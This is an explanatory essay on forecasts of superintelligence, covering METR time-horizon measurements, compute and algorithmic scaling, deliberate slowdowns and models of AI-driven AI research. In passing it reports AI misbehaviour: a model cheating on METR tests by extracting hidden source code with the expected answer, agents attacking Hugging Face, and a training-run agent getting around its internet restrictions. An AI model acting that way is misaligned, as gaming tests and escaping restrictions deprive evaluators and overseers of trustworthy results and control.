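The project has at least revised its forecast in both directions. Forecasters who have properly absorbed the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, whereas a team that postponed its date whenever the deadline approached could. The size of the revisions is more troubling, because a median that moves by years twice in under twelve months is too imprecise to plan around.

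The team has done better at predicting measurable developments a few months ahead. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were coming true about a month late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent or a median of 84 per cent, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July they revised the overall figure to about 75 per cent.

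Benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65 per cent average. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. A member of the forecasting team replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. That is good evidence that customers find the products useful, but the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on uplift.

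By November, the same team said that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either this acceleration grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, or the team's estimates of it are unreliable. Unreliable estimates are hard to rule out until more evidence is public. The team responds quickly to evidence and openly reports its errors, but it has not yet shown that it can predict the year of a milestone like SAR.

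### Forecasts of test scores and forecasts of work

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

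Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the opposite error, with forecasters expecting more progress in 2025 than occurred. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably good arguments for models reaching an eight-hour time horizon by then. Progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

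The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, so a comparison that stops at the end of 2025 misses most of it. The results also show the risk of judging a group of forecasters on a single year.

Predicting a test score is easier than predicting what AI will do to a job. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that its anonymous editors considered settled by August 2026. The only one that came true was that by 2025 AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has a marking scheme. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Five hand-picked predictions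 can't establish a success rate.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps explain the difference. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's standard tasks, but it was around twenty times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, the horizon was only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. AI can therefore handle easily checked tasks some forty to sixty times as long as the internal tasks it can handle.

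METR's November estimate also relied mainly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's progress on such tests could have doubled in speed while its ordinary work sped up much less.

People may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, METR asked experienced software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The developers were 19 per cent slower with AI, but believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools they used are now badly out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity. It is still a reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from self-reported productivity gains, as one of the AI Futures Project's November methods did.

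### Who makes the forecasts

Each forecasting method has its own bias. Surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about AI, since they are more likely to enter the field. Forecasting websites need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they choose narrow targets, which AI may reach sooner than the broader ability people care about. A model of AI progress usually comes from one small team, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempts by independent researchers to reproduce such models.

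The best-known forecasters are closely connected. Mother Jones noted that Cotra, of METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who cited METR's report in November. Redwood Research thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on its assessment of Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, and the RAND review thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo. Comments from careful readers improve a forecast, but when the same people comment on several forecasts, they can also spread the same mistake.

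METR depends on Anthropic for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. A forecast of early arrival attracts money and talent, which may speed up AI development, but it may also alarm governments into slowing it.

The RAND review rates growth in computing power, investment and the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, but gives specific dates a low rating. "Robust" here means consistent and independent, not accurate. The rating for the shift towards earlier dates still looks generous. Surveys and forecasting websites and models all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them were watching the same AI models and often the same METR charts.

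### What to take from a median and a distribution

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It isn't necessarily the year in which the forecaster expects the event, and it doesn't show how widely the other possible dates are spread. Two people with a median of 2034 could give very different probabilities that the event will happen by 2028.

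A wide forecast is harder to prove wrong than a narrow one. The middle half of Scott Alexander's forecast for AGI in Astral Codex Ten runs from 2027 to 2045, so an arrival in 2028 or 2044 would fit it equally well. The width partly reflects ignorance, but the full range is more useful than the median for making decisions. A student starting a five-year degree at the end of 2026 might conclude from a median of 2034 that they have time to graduate and find a job before AGI arrives. Alexander's full forecast gives a one-in-four chance that it arrives before the student's second year is over, and the same chance that it still hasn't arrived when the student is nearing forty.

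## What would have to be true for a date around 2030?

Most forecasts of ASI by about 2030 extend recent trends in AI a few years into the future. For such a date to be right, those trends have to continue and have to measure abilities that lead to ASI. In the table, "training compute" means the computing power used to build a model.

| Assumption | What happens to the date if it fails |
|---|---|
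| Success on measured tasks carries over to other work | Later for ASI, though automated programming could still arrive on time |
| Training compute keeps growing | Later, because better methods must supply more of the progress |
| Algorithms keep improving | Later, because each gain then needs more computing power |
| Money, chips, power and data suffice | Later, possibly by decades |
| Nobody slows development on purpose | Later, by an amount that depends on how long and how widely people slow it |

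Every failure in the table delays ASI. The main thing that could bring it sooner is AI speeding up AI research, which would shorten the time each further improvement takes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR uses the results to fit a curve showing the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve gives an even chance of success.

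The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

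METR wants long tasks that form a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by doing one each.

In January, METR (2026) reported that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 196 days across models since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for the same models also shifted, falling by 35 and 57 per cent for two old versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55 per cent for GPT-5.

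### From 16 hours to a working year

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working year would take about seven doublings of the horizon, so the date depends on how long those doublings take.

| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | When the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
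|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate of April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019, rounded up | Spring 2030 |

Without the rounding, the slowest trend gets there at the end of 2029.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer METR measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon was 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, it needs 5.6 more doublings to reach a working year. That would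 take until May 2028 at the new rate, or until about the end of 2029 at seven months per doubling. If these secondhand figures are right, the harder tasks leave the dates roughly unchanged.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to work out an upper limit.

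For the same reason, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring, and the extrapolation in the table starts at that limit. Only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR acknowledges that it had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest. Measuring a one-year horizon this way would mean timing professionals on tasks that take a year or longer, so the results might arrive after the date they were supposed to predict.

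Some models also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model made such attempts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task without cheating.

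The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar and doesn't show that a model is reliable. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent success was only about four hours. Getting from four hours to 2,000 takes nine doublings instead of seven, which adds about six months at the fastest of METR's rates and 14 months at the slowest.

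Kokotajlo's April forecast for an Automated Coder assumes that the 80 per cent horizon will double at a faster and faster rate. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would not reach the one year he thought necessary until spring 2029, after his median date.

### Does success carry over to other work?

A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks would succeed half the time at software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year, but it would still not be ASI. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that field is nearly seven doublings behind, or more than two years at four months per doubling.

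METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves other people or AI agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Negotiating a company merger differs on every count, because the other side pushes back, money is limited, one careless email can end the talks, and no program can score the result. Witkin is right that a trend in software can't give a date for everything else. But he goes too far in concluding that readers can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, since programming is itself a large part of knowledge work.

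One reason to expect progress on the two kinds of work to diverge is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This is easiest where software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, on which models work without external tools. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

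Results from real workplaces support this caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. AI could do internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths that forecasters infer from general test scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

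Starting the extrapolation at 16 minutes in October 2026 gives much later dates. A working year is then 13 doublings away, which takes until early 2031 at four months per doubling and until 2034 at seven months. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied, which would push the dates back further.

Part of the gap comes from how METR and the companies time their tasks. METR's professionals are new to each project, and Naam himself notes that a specialist who knows the project well may do the same work up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, 16 minutes at OpenAI corresponds to nearly three hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, which is less than two doublings, or around seven months.

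OpenAI's own figures also look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at a success rate of around 23 per cent had more than doubled in seven months. Together with Naam's figures, this suggests that agents are completing more long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Their success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

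On some software projects, though, AI does better than its measured horizon suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents writing a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the instructions were unusually precise. The essay argued that by the end of 2026 agents would probably no longer struggle with half of all 24-hour tasks, which is consistent with November's estimate of a working week. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider late forecasts if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. These examples come close to meeting that condition, but only for software.

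METR's November update also tried to measure judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models still improved on the first task, where METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. Without such a trend, nobody can extrapolate a date for ASI the way they can for long software tasks.

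### More computing power and better algorithms

Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI examined the trend in 2024. Epoch's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms also halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, the two trends were equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 11 each year.

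If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, this combined measure would grow at about 43 per cent of its former pace (ln 2.8 ÷ ln 11). Progress that would have taken four years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, would take more than nine years, until 2036.

Even that may be optimistic, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments also need chips. The recent acceleration at Anthropic has renewed this argument. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. But METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both could be right, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and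 staff. If rising budgets caused the acceleration, it may end when budget growth slows.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason to expect slower progress in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), where he argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a model needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times as much computing power to think about each answer. Longer thinking is also expensive, because the company pays for the extra computing on every question.

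Expanding reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first because it was such a small part of training. If it uses 1 per cent of a model's training compute, making it ten times as large adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. Companies could therefore make several huge increases with little extra compute, but they can't repeat them. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

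A forum post on METR's January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, similarly predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of this yet. But METR measured it on checkable tasks, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best, and the prediction also covers 2027, which hasn't started.

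Growth that will eventually level off often looks exponential at first, so an exponential fit to past data can't show whether a slowdown is coming. METR prefers an exponential fit because it has seen no slowing so far, and it notes that small differences in the early data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

### Why 2030 keeps coming up

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that by the end of the decade companies could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as went into GPT-4. That was enough for the computation used in training to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030.

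Epoch examined four limits and found that electricity was the tightest. A run of that size would draw about six gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. The supply of advanced chips came next, followed by data. Companies had already used much of the good text on the internet, but they could add images and video and have models generate more data. The most distant limit was the time that chips need to exchange results, which eventually stops extra chips from speeding up a run.

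*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a later study by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute, projected that the largest single training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch's earlier estimate is within that range, so the later projection still implies a need for the output of several power stations.

Epoch thought that the 2030 run, though feasible, would require hundreds of billions of dollars, which companies would invest only if they expected AI to earn it back. Demand inside the industry is high. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62 per cent in a month. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 per researcher.

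Spending more on AI doesn't always buy proportionally more progress, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared AI models with people in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spent roughly $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, but considers this figure very uncertain. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated the budget above which people were better value than each model. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models may do better.

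Investment can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today and the price triples every year, it will cost $81 billion after four years and about $2.2 trillion after seven, or about 7 per cent of the United States' annual output. Well before then, growth in the computing used for training would have to slow towards the rate at which chips improve, perhaps 40 per cent more computing per dollar each year.

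The pace of compute growth helps explain why 2030 recurs in forecasts. A tenfold increase in training compute takes 20 months when compute grows fourfold a year, but nearly seven years when it grows by 40 per cent a year. If ASI needs two more tenfold increases, it arrives in a little over three years if the boom lasts, or in almost 14 years if the boom ends now. Compute grows by about as much in one year of the boom as in four years afterwards, so forecasters think ASI is more likely to arrive in the remaining boom years than in the years that follow. If ASI hasn't arrived when spending levels off, the wait could be long. Scott Alexander's forecast for AGI follows this pattern, with a high chance in the next few years and a lower chance spread over many later years.

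The argument shows that ASI is more likely to arrive in a given year before 2030 than in a given year after it, but not that it is likely to arrive before 2030, because nobody knows how many tenfold increases it needs or whether any number would be enough. The boom could also outlast 2030 if AI raises economic output enough to support far larger investments.

### A deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments may choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. In 2026, OpenAI did so several times. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

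The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, but that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

The pauses don't seem to have delayed progress by much. Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. A pause at one company also has little effect on the date if its rivals keep going. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so companies may resume with more computing power and make up some of the lost time.

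A lasting slowdown would matter more. If the horizon would otherwise reach a working year in mid-2028, halving the rate of progress from the end of 2026 would delay that until the end of 2029. OpenAI has also shifted some effort to safety and alignment without stopping anything. Its documented working time in those areas rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into that work.

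OpenAI proposed using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score means better prediction. It has the advantage of not depending on any particular set of test questions, but it would miss improvements from later stages, including reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models kept getting better at software.

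Readers who want the chance of ASI by a certain date have to estimate for themselves how likely a slowdown is and how much it would lower that chance. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI a 50 per cent chance by 2030 if nobody slows development. A reader who thinks a serious slowdown is 40 per cent likely, and that it would cut the chance of ASI by 2030 to 10 per cent, should put the overall chance at 34 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1).

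## Could AI research by AI lead quickly from human level to superintelligence?

Most forecasts of ASI by about 2030 assume that AI will take over AI research and then improve itself faster than people could. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he did not allow for discoveries becoming harder to make. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and the extra research effort from better AI may or may not outweigh the growing difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion.

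### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones devised in the 1990s for technology in general:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

- **A** is the level of AI software. When A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to build a model of a given ability.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **R** is research effort.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.6, it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
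- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.
- **k** is a constant that sets the units.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does the research, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r = λ/β is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

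| | Progress speeds up | Progress slows down |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling | About 7% less than the last | About 7% more than the last |
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4.3 months | 14.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 5 years | 9.3 years |

Both examples start from Epoch AI's estimate of the past pace, one doubling every eight months. If that pace stayed constant, ten doublings would take six years and eight months, so an r of 1.2 saves less than two years. The equation in the first column reaches infinity after about ten years, so it must stop applying before then.

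The ratio r determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but the size of the change depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, r is still 1.2, yet each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, rather than 7 per cent less.

The table also leaves out what happens when AI takes over the research. A company that replaced a few thousand researchers with a far larger number of AI ones would raise R almost at once. A tenfold rise in R would immediately make progress about four times as fast if λ is 0.6, and two and a half times as fast if λ is 0.4. In the first year, A would double about seven times in the first case and three and a half times in the second, compared with one and a half times at the old pace. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even if r is below 1, though it then slows.

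### What the evidence says about r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined past progress in AI and other software. They concluded that r is probably a little above 1, though values well above or below that also fit the evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1. When progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. They assume that A has tripled each year and that staff numbers and computing for experiments have roughly tripled too, so the two growth rates are about equal.

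That result could easily be wrong. Other estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled each year, the first figure gives an r of 0.4 and the second 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made total effort grow faster than threefold a year, r is lower than estimated. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI.

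### Can AI labour replace experiments?

AI research requires experiments as well as labour, and experiments use a great deal of computing power. The simple model leaves this out by assuming that AI labour alone can supply the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of models.

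Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. If labour grows with A while the number of chips stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and progress speeds up only if r is above 2. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, the loop is even weaker, because extra AI researchers have to wait for chips.

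People who expect a fast intelligence explosion reply that a better researcher learns more from each experiment, and that an experiment of a given size needs less computing power when software is more efficient. Sceptics answer that companies need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which keep growing.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle the dispute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline calculation, they found that labour and computing can substitute for each other, which favours an intelligence explosion. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, they found that the two are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the data come from only four companies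 and most of them predate AI agents that can run experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing power and see what they achieve. It could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper.

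Companies will also acquire more chips, because better AI brings in more money to buy them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This second loop could relieve a shortage of computing power, but it works more slowly than the software loop because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

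### How much research AI does already

Anthropic publishes the most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Cunningham and colleagues cite several others. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

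None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher and less reliable. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model and its risks. According to The Indian Express, by October those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

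METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and question framing. The October figures came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

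Suppose a project takes six weeks of programming and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project still takes four and a half weeks, so it finishes only a little over twice as fast.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, because METR looked at results as well as opinions. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and past gains in efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 key staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced long passages of the report.

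The 1.9-fold speed-up comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR judged the figure to be more uncertain than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and their scores make that explanation much harder to defend. Including unreleased models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5.

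METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR thought other causes had probably contributed heavily to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly helped people with their research and rarely made important advances on its own.

Lifland and colleagues stress that the 1.7-fold speed-up they infer from this guess is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. If better algorithms supplied 43 per cent of past progress, as Epoch's older figures imply, and growth in computing did not change, algorithms must now be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before to produce that speed-up. By a rough calculation with the equation, with λ at 0.6, this takes five times as much research effort. That is a lot to expect from AI assistants while researchers still compete for chips to run experiments.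 Either research responds more strongly to effort than this example assumes, or AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed.

METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that one reason is the index's focus on easily checked tasks. Another is that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. The estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

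METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against the sceptics' argument about experiments, because METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That analysis is worth comparing with the company's earlier public statements, because METR found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as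 quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Progress can double its pace without continuing to accelerate. If AI assistants raise research effort once, progress speeds up and then slows again as ideas get harder to find. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. METR compared the average pace over a year with the average before it, which can't distinguish a one-time boost from a self-sustaining acceleration.

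In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. The lead author works at METR, but the calculation predates METR's report on Anthropic. In Epoch's data, doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if research effort doubles whenever A does, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

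They then estimated how much each point had sped up engineers so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported were accurate, it would be only 9 per cent per point. Doubling A would then raise research effort by about half, and the loop would fade.

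This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent per point to about 7, so 9 per cent is enough. But the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and a twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds.

The 9 per cent figure is also an average over more than a year. The latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did, and Lifland and colleagues argue that they must. By extrapolating the rise in AI's contribution per point, they projected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If research effort doubled between Mythos 5 and the best model of October, and the October model scores less than 4.5 points higher, the loop has already passed the threshold. The Slack polls are the only public evidence of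 such a doubling.

### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Project's computer model of this feedback loop treats programming and judgement separately. In the first stage, AI gradually takes over programming, which lets researchers run experiments faster. The forecasters use METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will fully automate programming. Even then, a company has a limited number of chips, so progress depends on its judgement about which experiments to run.

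The second stage therefore concerns research taste. Better taste partly makes up for a shortage of computing power, because researchers waste fewer experiments on poor ideas. When AI can match the best human researchers in both taste and programming, the company no longer needs people for research, and the model has reached SAR.

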